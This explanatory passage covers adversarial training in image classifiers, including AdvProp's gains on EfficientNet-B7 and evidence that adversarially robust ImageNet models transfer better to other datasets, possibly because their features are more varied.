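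AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large image network of the time, by 0.7 points. The improvements were larger on sets of corrupted, unusual and restyled images, so AdvProp helped out-of-distribution generalisation more than clean generalisation. It was not designed to make networks robust to attack, and its success doesn't mean that standard adversarial training has the same benefits.

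In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet models. The adversarially trained models were less accurate on ImageNet itself, but after further training on other image datasets they often did better than the ordinary ones. This tests how useful a network's features are for new tasks, not how well an unchanged network handles unfamiliar images.

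One possible explanation is that adversarial training removes patterns that predict labels only in the original dataset. According to Marty and colleagues, losing these patterns would lower accuracy on that dataset but could help on others. The remaining features need not be simpler, though. In Ramesh and colleagues' ResNet-18, the last hidden layer varied in many more directions after adversarial training than after ordinary training. The extra directions may be useful for new tasks, in which case robust networks would transfer well because their features are more varied.
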